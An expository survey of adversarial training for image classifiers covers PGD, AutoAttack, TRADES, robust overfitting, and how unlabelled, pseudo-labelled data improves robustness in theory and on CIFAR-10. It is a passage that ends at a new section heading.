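# Unlabelled data and adversarial weight perturbation in training robust neural networks

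## Adversarial training and the two gaps it leaves

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck". Someone who knows the network's weights can usually make it return a wrong label by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which an attack alters the training pictures at every training step and the network learns from the altered versions.

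Adversarially trained networks resist attack far better than ordinary ones, but they still misclassify many attacked pictures that they would have classified correctly without the attack. They also do much worse on attacked pictures from outside the training set than on attacked training pictures. Researchers have tried to close these two gaps by adding unlabelled pictures to the training set, and by training the network so that its loss stays low even when its weights shift in the direction that raises it most.

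### Attacks of a stated size

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example as follows. Take a classifier that gives a score $g_k(x)$ to each class $k$ and returns the class with the highest score, and take a picture $x$ that it correctly puts in class $c$. A valid picture $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

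$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z) \le \epsilon,$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. The pictures within $\epsilon$ of $x$ form the perturbation ball. The usual choice of $d$ is the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single colour value, which makes the "ball" a box: the attacker may move every value up or down by as much as $\epsilon$, each independently of the rest. On CIFAR-10 the usual setting is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so this allows eight levels of change to each of the 3,072 values in a picture. Unless another size appears, the figures below use this setting.

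CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures, 32 pixels square, in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains about 600,000 pictures of digits from Google's street photographs. Most of the networks in this field are residual networks, stacks of blocks in which each block adds a correction to its own input. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, made them shallower and wider, and their notation is still used. For example, WRN-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers, each (after the first) ten times as wide as in the original design, and 36.5 million parameters. The PreAct ResNet-18 is a smaller residual network that researchers often use when they need to train many models.

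### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small over pictures $x$ with labels $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

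Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximization is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization trains the network on the resulting inputs. A very small value of this objective would rule out every attack within $\mathcal{S}$, including ones nobody has invented. But computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so in practice training uses an approximation.

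That approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). One step reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The attack computes how the loss would change with each colour value (the gradient), keeps only the sign, and moves each value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value that has left the box to its nearest edge. Suppose a colour value is 120 on the 0–255 scale, with $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$ on the same scale. The attacker may use any value from 112 to 128. The attack starts at a random point in this range, say 125. If the gradient is positive, the value moves to 127. If the gradient is positive again, the next step would take the value to 129, so the projection returns it to 128.

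For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps of size 2 for every training picture and then updated the weights on the result. Each step needs a pass forward and back through the network, so an update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. A one-step attack needs less computation but did not work at this perturbation size. The network overfitted to the narrow set of examples the attack produced and had no resistance to PGD.

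Adversarial training follows the gradient at an approximate worst case. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima, but real networks satisfy neither condition. Mądry and colleagues support the method with experiments instead. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses.

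### The accuracy gap

Their wide CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly (its standard accuracy) and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack (its robust accuracy). The 41.5-point difference is the accuracy gap. The same architecture reaches 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by about eight points.

Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, since a picture counts as robust whenever this attack fails on it. Croce and Hein traced many inflated figures to PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant therefore leaves PGD without a gradient to follow, even though the network's decisions stay the same.

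Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail. On 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten points. For one CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, robust accuracy was 79.7% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.2% under all four. The network of Mądry and colleagues dropped much less, from 47.0% to 44.0%. AutoAttack has since become the standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack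 Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, went after the accuracy gap directly. They split the robust error into the ordinary error and a boundary error, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. Against a perfect attacker, the boundary error is the accuracy gap. Their training loss, TRADES, has a term for each part. In the form now common it is

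$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta\,\max_{x_i'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i)\,\|\,f(x_i')\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's vector of class probabilities and $x_i'$ ranges over the ball around $x_i$. The cross-entropy term (CE) rewards correct answers on unmodified pictures. The Kullback–Leibler term (KL) measures how far the predicted probabilities move under attack and so pushes the decision boundary away from the data; $\beta$ sets its weight. Only the cross-entropy term contains the label $y_i$. Zhang and colleagues noted the consequence themselves: pictures without labels can help to estimate the KL term.

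Raising $\beta$ increases robust accuracy but lowers standard accuracy. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and $\epsilon = 0.031$ (just under 8/255), raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered standard accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a WRN-34-10 and $\beta = 6$, TRADES reached 84.9% standard accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. The gap between standard and robust accuracy shrank from about 40 points to 28, and about two of those 12 points came from lower standard accuracy.

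A smaller accuracy gap is not always an improvement. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between adjacent strips of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the strips is always right without an attack and always wrong under one. A classifier that labels every input positive is right half the time in both conditions, so it has no accuracy gap.

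### The robust generalisation gap

The other gap, called the robust generalisation gap, is the difference between a network's accuracy on attacked training pictures and its accuracy on attacked test pictures. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that a PreAct ResNet-18, after 200 epochs (passes through the training set) of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, correctly classified 84% of training pictures and 43% of test pictures under a ten-step PGD attack, a gap of 41 points. In ordinary training, the gap on unmodified pictures stays below ten points. Proposed reasons for the larger gap include that robust learning needs more data and that the loss rises sharply when the weights change.

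Both gaps are about 41 points here by coincidence. The accuracy gap is standard test accuracy minus robust test accuracy, while the robust generalisation gap is robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy. A network that classified 85% of unmodified test pictures correctly, and withstood attack on half the training pictures and half the test pictures, would have an accuracy gap of 35 points and no robust generalisation gap.

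In real methods, too, a gap can narrow for reasons other than better robustness. Raising $\beta$ in TRADES can narrow the accuracy gap by lowering standard accuracy, which is not part of the robust generalisation gap. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* compares five training methods. Stopping plain adversarial training at around epoch 100 gave the smallest robust generalisation gap of the five, but not the highest robust test accuracy. At that point the network withstood attack on only about 60% of the training pictures, some 20 percentage points lower than at epoch 200. Much of the narrowing therefore came from doing worse on the training set, which does not benefit the classifier's users.

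### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Stopping early raises robust test accuracy compared with training to the end. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust test accuracy throughout training. They cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update) at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training set kept decreasing. They called this robust overfitting. Comparable overfitting is rare in ordinary deep learning, where the usual practice is to train for as long as possible.

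The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The table converts their error rates under $\ell_\infty$ attacks into robust test accuracy.

| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Best during training | End of training | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

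The ImageNet figure is the least certain because robust accuracy varied by several points across the last epochs. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother accuracy curves, but robust accuracy peaked lower and showed the same decline. Wider networks reached a higher peak in robust accuracy, which still declined afterwards.

This result complicated comparisons between training methods. The published TRADES figure of 56.6% came from an early checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, robust accuracy dropped from 55.9% to 49.4%. When they kept the best checkpoint of plain adversarial training, it reached 57.7% under the same kind of attack, slightly ahead of TRADES. (They describe both networks as a WRN-28-10, although Zhang and colleagues report a WRN-34-10 for TRADES; if anything, the plain method had the smaller network.)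 Croce and Hein also found the two about level under AutoAttack, measuring 53.4% for the early-stopped model and 53.1% for TRADES. Early stopping therefore became the baseline, because a new method that beats only the final checkpoint of plain adversarial training may have achieved no more than early stopping would have.

Choosing the checkpoint by its test accuracy is a form of cheating, but here it raised the measured accuracy only slightly. A PreAct ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust test accuracy when the checkpoint was chosen using 1,000 held-back training images, compared with 53.3% when it was chosen using the test set. Rice and colleagues also tried penalising large weights, masking parts of the images, and blending pairs of images. None of these methods matched early stopping when training ran to the end. Only adding 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier clearly improved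 on early stopping alone, and the two combined raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

Researchers still disagree about why robust test accuracy falls. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose an explanation based on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Early in training, when the loss is large, detecting wheels helps because it separates cars and trucks from the eight other classes. But it also raises the score for "truck" on every picture of a car, where the label gives "truck" a probability of zero. Once the loss is small, the network can reduce it further most easily by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have. It then loses evidence that would have helped it classify attacked pictures it has not seen.

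To test this, they recorded how much each internal feature contributed to the correct class's score on attacked test images, averaged these contributions within each class, and added up the positive similarities between classes. With ten classes, the total can be at most 90. For a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, epoch 108, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. Robust accuracy at the same three points was 36.9%, 47.8% and 42.5%. Training on softer labels, which use another network's probabilities in place of a single correct class, kept the total nearly level between the best and last checkpoints and reduced robust overfitting.

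The two quantities clearly move together, but that does not show which causes the other, and Wei and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis. They support it with a proof for a simple linear classifier with three classes. Above a certain attack size, minimising the adversarial loss sets the weight on shared features to zero, even though a positive weight would make correct classification under attack more likely. But the proof takes the loss over the whole distribution of data, so there is no finite training set to overfit. It explains how a lower adversarial loss can come with lower robust accuracy, but not why robust accuracy falls on test pictures while accuracy on the training pictures keeps rising. A direct test would hold the use of shared features constant while training continued. The soft-label experiments come closest to this, but softer labels also change much else about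 training.

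## Why inputs without labels can be enough

The 500,000 extra images that helped Rice and colleagues carried labels from an ordinary classifier rather than from people. Such images can help because much of what adversarial training has to learn does not depend on labels. A network gets an attacked picture wrong either because it was wrong about the original or because the attack changed its answer. With $B(x)$ for the perturbation ball around $x$, this gives

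$$\Pr[\exists x'\in B(x): f(x')\neq y] \;\le\; \Pr[f(x)\neq y] \;+\; \Pr[\exists x'\in B(x): f(x')\neq f(x)].$$

The classification term, $\Pr[f(x)\neq y]$, is the ordinary error rate, and measuring it requires labels. The stability term depends only on how the network's outputs compare with each other, so unlabelled images work as well as labelled ones for measuring it.

The boundary error in TRADES leaves out pictures that the network already misclassifies, so measuring it requires labels. The stability term also counts those pictures if an attack can change the network's answer, so it can exceed the boundary error by up to the ordinary error rate. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the classification term is 12.7% and the stability term is between 41.5% and 54.2%. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) worked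 on stability with unlabelled data because the stability term is much larger than the classification term.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) turned the split into a learning guarantee in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. They showed that the robust error is at most the sum of the stability term, the error on the labelled training examples, and the usual allowance for overfitting, which shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows. But their stability term is an average over the whole distribution of inputs, and a learner has only a sample. The robust generalisation gap suggests that this sample may have to be large, but we need a specific model of the data to calculate how large.

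### Two Gaussian clouds

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proposed the model that most of this theory uses. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is a list of $d$ numbers,

$$x = y\mu + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The vector $\mu$ is unknown and has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate can be far larger, but a classifier can still tell the classes apart by adding up evidence from many coordinates. The attacker may shift every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$.

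When $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$, a single labelled example is enough for 99% standard accuracy, but robustness requires many more. Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learning algorithm with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples misclassifies roughly half of all attacked inputs, which is no better than always giving the same answer. A simple averaging rule succeeds with about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, so the bound is tight up to a logarithmic factor.

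The proof treats $\mu$ as random and estimates it from the training examples. With few examples, the best estimate is a vector $\bar z$ whose coordinates are all smaller than $\epsilon$, so the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given only the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, and no classifier learned from that data can separate them. This attack works against every learning algorithm because it depends only on the training data.

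Every example in this proof has a label. Removing labels cannot make learning easier, so the bound also applies to the total number of inputs, labelled or not. The bound does not determine how many of those inputs need labels.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, answered this with self-training. They set the noise to $\sigma^2=\sqrt{n_0 d}$, where $n_0$ is the number of labelled examples that gives a passable standard classifier, and assumed that $d$ is much larger than $n_0$. Their learner averages the labelled examples, flipping the sign of the negative ones:

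$$\hat\theta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i, \qquad f(x)=\mathrm{sign}(\hat\theta^\top x).$$

A classifier built by averaging $n_0$ labelled inputs has a standard error of at most a third. With $4\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many labels, its robust error is at most 0.1%. In self-training, the classifier from the first $n_0$ labels assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled inputs, and the learner averages those inputs in the same way. The robust error is again at most 0.1% with $288\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}\cdot n_0$ unlabelled inputs. Self-training therefore needs more unlabelled inputs as the dimension $d$ grows, but no more than $n_0$ labels.

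Uesato and colleagues independently proved a similar theorem, in which one labelled example and a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled inputs bring the robust error down to 1%. They assume much less noise, with $\sigma$ at most $d^{1/4}/32$. At that level a single labelled example already gives a nearly perfect standard classifier, so almost every pseudo-label is correct. The theorem of Carmon and colleagues covers a harder case, where up to a third of the pseudo-labels may be wrong.

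### A case in numbers

For a linear classifier the robust error has an exact formula. The score $y\,\theta^\top x$ has mean $\mu^\top\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|$, and the classifier is right when the score is positive. The worst attack moves each coordinate by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$, where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The classifier therefore fails under attack whenever the original score is below $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$, and

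$$\text{robust error}=Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta-\epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives the standard error.

Take $n_0=100$ and $d=10^8$, so that $d/n_0=10^6$, with $\epsilon=0.2$ and every coordinate of $\mu$ equal to 1. Then $\sigma=(n_0d)^{1/4}\approx316$. Averaging 100 labelled examples reduces the noise in each weight to $316/10=31.6$, around a true value of 1. This gives

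- $\mu^\top\theta\approx d$ and $\|\theta\|\approx 31.6\sqrt d$, so $\mu^\top\theta/(\sigma\|\theta\|)\approx1.00$ and the standard error is $Q(1.00)\approx16\%$;
- $\|\theta\|_1\approx25.2\,d$, because the average size of a normal variable is about 0.8 of its standard deviation, so $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1/(\sigma\|\theta\|)\approx5.05$ and the robust error is $Q(-4.05)$, which is over 99.99%.

This classifier does far worse under attack than one that always answers $+1$, which would be right half the time.

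The classifier then labels another $160n_0=16{,}000$ inputs, and we average over those to get a second classifier. About 16% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. Correct labels contribute $+\mu$ to the average and wrong ones contribute $-\mu$, so the signal in each weight drops from 1 to $0.84-0.16=0.68$. But the noise drops much further, from 31.6 to $316/\sqrt{16{,}000}=2.5$. The table compares the two classifiers with one trained on 16,000 correct labels.

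| Averaged over | $\mu^\top\theta/(\sigma\Vert\theta\Vert)$ | $\epsilon\Vert\theta\Vert_1/(\sigma\Vert\theta\Vert)$ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 correct labels | 1.00 | 5.05 | 16% | over 99.99% |
| 16,000 pseudo-labels | 8.33 | 5.05 | practically 0 | 0.05% |
| 16,000 correct labels | 11.74 | 5.06 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The attack weakens the three classifiers by almost the same amount. They differ in how well their weights align with $\mu$, and unlabelled inputs improve that alignment.

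In this example the averaging rule fails with 100 labels, but another method might not. For a randomly drawn $\mu$, the lower bound rules out robustness only for learners with up to about 27 examples. In higher dimensions the bound can exclude every method that uses 100 labels. With $n_0=100$ and $d=10^{10}$, it rules out robustness for any learner with fewer than about 200 examples.

### Wrong labels and irrelevant inputs

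If a share $p$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the average points along $\gamma\mu$, where $\gamma=1-2p$. As long as $p$ is below one half, the wrong labels weaken the signal but don't reverse it. The signal is zero at $p=0.5$ and points in the opposite direction when $p$ is larger.

The noise also has to cancel, and the model makes this easier because the first classifier's pseudo-labels depend only on the input's component along its weight vector. In all other directions, the noise is unrelated to the pseudo-label, so it averages out just as it would with correct labels. This isn't guaranteed for real networks. If an ordinary classifier labels most pictures of one kind of cat as dogs, a network trained on its pseudo-labels can learn that mistake, and more pictures of the same kind will only reinforce it.

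The effect of wrong labels also explains most of the gap between the constants 4 and 288. The signal shrinks by $\gamma$, so $\tilde n$ pseudo-labelled inputs are worth about $\gamma^2\tilde n$ correctly labelled ones. In the example above, 16,000 pseudo-labels are worth about 7,500 correct labels, a little less than half as much per label. The proof by Carmon and colleagues assumes only that $\gamma$ is at least 1/6, which multiplies the number of inputs required by 36, and it doubles the allowance for noise. Together these give a factor of 72, and 4 times 72 is 288. The theorem therefore requires about 1.15 million unlabelled inputs in a case where, by the exact formula, 16,000 are plenty. Because the proof is so cautious, the constant 288 is a poor guide to how many more inputs are needed when labels are missing.

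Unlabelled collections also contain inputs that belong to neither class. Carmon and colleagues modelled these as pure noise and assumed that only a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs is relevant. The irrelevant inputs add as much noise as the relevant ones but no signal, so the signal is multiplied by a further factor of $\alpha$. To keep the same ratio of signal to noise, the total number of inputs must grow as $1/\alpha^2$, and the number of relevant ones as $1/\alpha$. If half the inputs in the example were irrelevant, the learner would need 64,000 in total, 32,000 of them relevant, to do as well as it did with 16,000. Carmon and colleagues also proved that self-training cannot avoid this growth, at least for some choices of $\mu$ such as the all-ones vector. But the bound applies to a learner that treats every input alike, not to one that could recognise and drop the irrelevant inputs.

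### What the labels still have to supply

Zhai and colleagues proved that even one label can be enough to reach 1% robust error in the Gaussian model. Their method finds the direction along which the unlabelled inputs vary most. The two clouds sit on opposite sides of zero, so with enough inputs this direction lines up with $\mu$ or $-\mu$, and the labelled example determines which. The theorem requires a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to $d$, whereas self-training needs only about $\sqrt d$.

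This works because the classes form two separate clouds, so the inputs alone nearly determine the classes. If each label had been assigned by a coin toss, the method would find the same direction but learn nothing useful. Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* that unlabelled data cannot help classification without some assumption that connects inputs to labels, and that a wrong assumption can lower accuracy.

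Their own method lets the user decide how far to trust the current model. The attacker in their setting shifts the whole data distribution by a limited amount, instead of moving each input within a fixed ball. For every unlabelled input, the learner computes the adversarial loss $\phi_y$ under each of the $K$ possible labels $y$ and combines them as

$$\frac1\lambda\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{y} e^{\lambda\phi_y}\Big).$$

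Suppose an input has two possible labels, with losses of 0.2 and 3.0. A very negative $\lambda$ gives 0.2, which amounts to accepting the label the model already predicts. At $\lambda=0$ the result is the average, 1.6, and a very large positive $\lambda$ gives 3.0, the loss under the other label. Najafi and colleagues proved a bound on the true adversarial risk that holds when the labelled share of the data exceeds a minimum, which depends on how well the family of models suits the data. Changing the parameters can lower this minimum, so the theory covers data with very few labels, but the bound then becomes looser. For a badly matched family, the guarantee requires a positive $\lambda$.

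In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) dropped all assumptions about the distribution of the data and asked how many examples guarantee a good classifier from a fixed class. For ordinary learning, the answer depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The robust version, $\mathrm{VC}_{\mathcal U}$, also requires a classifier to give the same label to everything an attacker could turn a given point into. Because of this extra requirement, $\mathrm{VC}_{\mathcal U}$ is never larger than the VC dimension, and it can be far smaller.

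If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, a learner with unlabelled data needs a number of labels that grows only with $\mathrm{VC}_{\mathcal U}$. Without unlabelled data, the number of labels grows at least with the robust shattering dimension, which for some classes is arbitrarily large even though $\mathrm{VC}_{\mathcal U}$ is constant. The total number of examples does not fall, because unlabelled inputs replace the labelled ones that supervised learning would have used. Ordinary learning has no comparable saving in this worst-case setting.

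Their algorithm resembles self-training:

1. For each classifier in the class, mark as a mistake every input on which an attack could change its answer. This reduces the complexity of the class to $\mathrm{VC}_{\mathcal U}$.
2. Learn a first classifier from the labelled examples, aiming only at low ordinary error.
3. Use it to label the unlabelled inputs.
4. Run a supervised robust learner on the result.

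The first classifier may be easy to attack, as in the Gaussian model, because its only job is to supply labels.

The guarantee weakens when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Let $\eta$ be the lowest robust error in the class. The pseudo-labels are then wrong on a share $\eta$ of the inputs, or slightly more. Even the best robust classifier can have an error of $2\eta$ against the pseudo-labels, and going back to the true labels can add another $\eta$, so the algorithm guarantees an error of about $3\eta$. Attias and colleagues also proved that getting arbitrarily close to $\eta$ takes at least as many labels as the known lower bound for supervised learning, even if the learner knows the distribution of inputs exactly. With a number of labels on the order of $\mathrm{VC}_{\mathcal U}$, on some problems no learner can get the error much below $1.5\eta$. The best achievable multiple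 of $\eta$, between 1.5 and 3, is an open question.

If the best network of a given design had a robust error of 10%, this result would guarantee an error of at most about 30% with few labels. If the best network's error were above 33%, it would guarantee nothing. Nobody knows $\eta$ for CIFAR-10. The Gaussian example is a favourable case, because the classifier with weights $\mu$ has a robust error of practically zero. These are worst-case results, so self-training may do much better on real images.

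### When more data helps and when it hurts

Some problems need no extra data for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, and a random minority of coordinates have the wrong sign. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for standard accuracy. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first becomes robust with a single labelled example. Images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, are almost purely black and white, and adding a layer that thresholds the pixels greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness. The same layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew, which fits the Gaussian model better.

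More data can also recover some of the standard accuracy lost through adversarial training. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses a small regression problem to show how this loss can arise even when the same predictor is best with and without an attack. The inputs lie mostly on whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, plus noise. An attack can move an input slightly to either side without changing the correct output, so the ideal predictor is a staircase.

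Ordinary training on a few examples fits a straight line, which is nearly right at the whole numbers, even those missing from the training data. Robust training has to make the predictor flat around every training point. With 40 examples, it produces a staircase with missing or misplaced steps, and its error on unmodified inputs is higher than that of ordinary training. With 25,000 examples, the training data cover every step, and robust training does better than ordinary training. The extra inputs don't need true labels, because the straight line already gives good outputs at the whole numbers. Self-training with 1,000 unlabelled inputs reduced the robust predictor's error on unmodified inputs to about that of ordinary training.

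Raghunathan and colleagues then trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. The gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the subsets grew, and they extrapolated that enough data would eliminate it. The trend supports this over the range they tested, but 50,000 labelled images are too few to show whether the gap closes completely or levels off.

Two other papers reached less encouraging results, again with Gaussian data. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, proved that extra data can widen the gap between adversarially trained and standard models on unmodified inputs. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2021), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, found that more data helps when the attack is weak but starts to hurt almost immediately when it is strong.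 When the attack is of medium strength, the test loss can fall, rise and fall again as data is added.

A simple linear learner shows how a difference can widen and how data can hurt performance. Every coordinate of $\mu$ is 1, each weight is restricted to the range from $-1$ to 1, and the learner is trained to maximize its average score. Ordinary training sets each weight to $+1$ or $-1$, matching the sign of that coordinate's average in the training data. Robust training does the same if the average exceeds $\epsilon$ in absolute value, and otherwise sets the weight to zero, because an attack could cancel the coordinate's contribution. The table gives the expected score on unmodified inputs as a share of the highest possible score.

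| Labelled examples | Ordinary training | Robust, $\epsilon=0.5$ | Robust, $\epsilon=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2$ | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| $4\sigma^2$ | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| $9\sigma^2$ | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

At $\epsilon=0.5$ the robust learner improves at every step, but ordinary training improves faster at first, so the difference between them grows from 0.06 to 0.11 before returning to 0.06. At $\epsilon=1.5$ the robust learner gets worse with more data. When there is little data, noise pushes some coordinates' averages above 1.5 in magnitude, usually with the correct sign, and the learner uses those coordinates. With more data the averages settle near 1, below the attack size, and the weights go to zero.

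An attack of that size can move the centre of one class past the midpoint between the two classes, so no classifier could be both accurate and robust. The correct solution to the training problem is then to ignore every coordinate. The theorems on self-training restrict $\epsilon$ to at most one half, where robustness is possible. Changing an image by 8/255 rarely alters what a person sees, so the case in which more data hurts is probably not relevant to CIFAR-10.

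## Training on pseudo-labelled examples

In the Gaussian model, a simple classifier labels the extra inputs and a second classifier averages over them. Carmon and colleagues carried the same two stages over to neural networks and called the method robust self-training (RST):

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled pictures, with no attack.
2. Run it on the unmodified extra pictures and record the class it predicts for each one. These pseudo-labels stay fixed from here on.
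3. Train a new network with a robust loss on both sets together.

The last stage minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; w\sum_{j=1}^{\tilde n} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta, \tilde x_j, \tilde y_j),$$

where the tildes mark extra pictures and their pseudo-labels, and $w$ sets how much an extra picture counts. Carmon and colleagues used the TRADES loss for $L_{\text{robust}}$, though any robust training loss would fit.

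As in the theory, the first network, which labels the data, does not have to be robust, and a robust one would label less accurately. The ordinary network in these experiments classified 96.0% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 84.9% for the published TRADES network, which would make almost four times as many labelling mistakes.

### Robust self-training on CIFAR-10

Both networks were WRN-28-10s. The 500,000 extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection that includes CIFAR-10 as a hand-labelled subset. A separate classifier chose them as likely to belong to CIFAR-10's ten classes. Robust training used $\beta=6$, a ten-step attack, and 39,000 weight updates on batches of 256 images, half labelled and half pseudo-labelled.

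That makes $39{,}000\times128$, or about 5 million, draws from each half. The network went through the 50,000 labelled pictures about 100 times and the 500,000 extra ones about 10 times. The two sets contribute equally to the loss, so an extra picture has a tenth of the weight of a labelled one ($w=0.1$). This makes sense if the extra pictures are less relevant and their labels less reliable. Training took 28 hours on four graphics processors, and Carmon and colleagues kept the number of updates down to limit the computation.

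Training on the pseudo-labelled examples gave 62.5% robust accuracy and 89.7% standard accuracy. The published TRADES network, which is slightly larger, reached 55.4% and 84.9%, with robust accuracy measured under the same PGD attack of 40 steps and five restarts. Robust accuracy was therefore 7.1 points higher and standard accuracy 4.8 points higher, so the gap between them narrowed only from 29.5 points to 27.2. Most of the gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 thus accompanied better classification of unmodified pictures, which one would not expect if the extra pictures only made predictions more stable.

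The extra pictures do not improve robustness without robust training. When Carmon and colleagues trained on the same pseudo-labels in the ordinary way, standard accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.4%, but robust accuracy was zero. Altering the existing pictures helped less than adding new ones. A network trained robustly to the end on the labelled set alone reached 47.5% robust accuracy. Masking out a random square of each picture raised this to 51.2%, while AutoAugment, a learned set of distortions that helps ordinary training a good deal, gave 47.4%. The runs on labelled pictures alone also showed robust overfitting, but the run with 500,000 extra pictures did not.

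### Removing labels that exist

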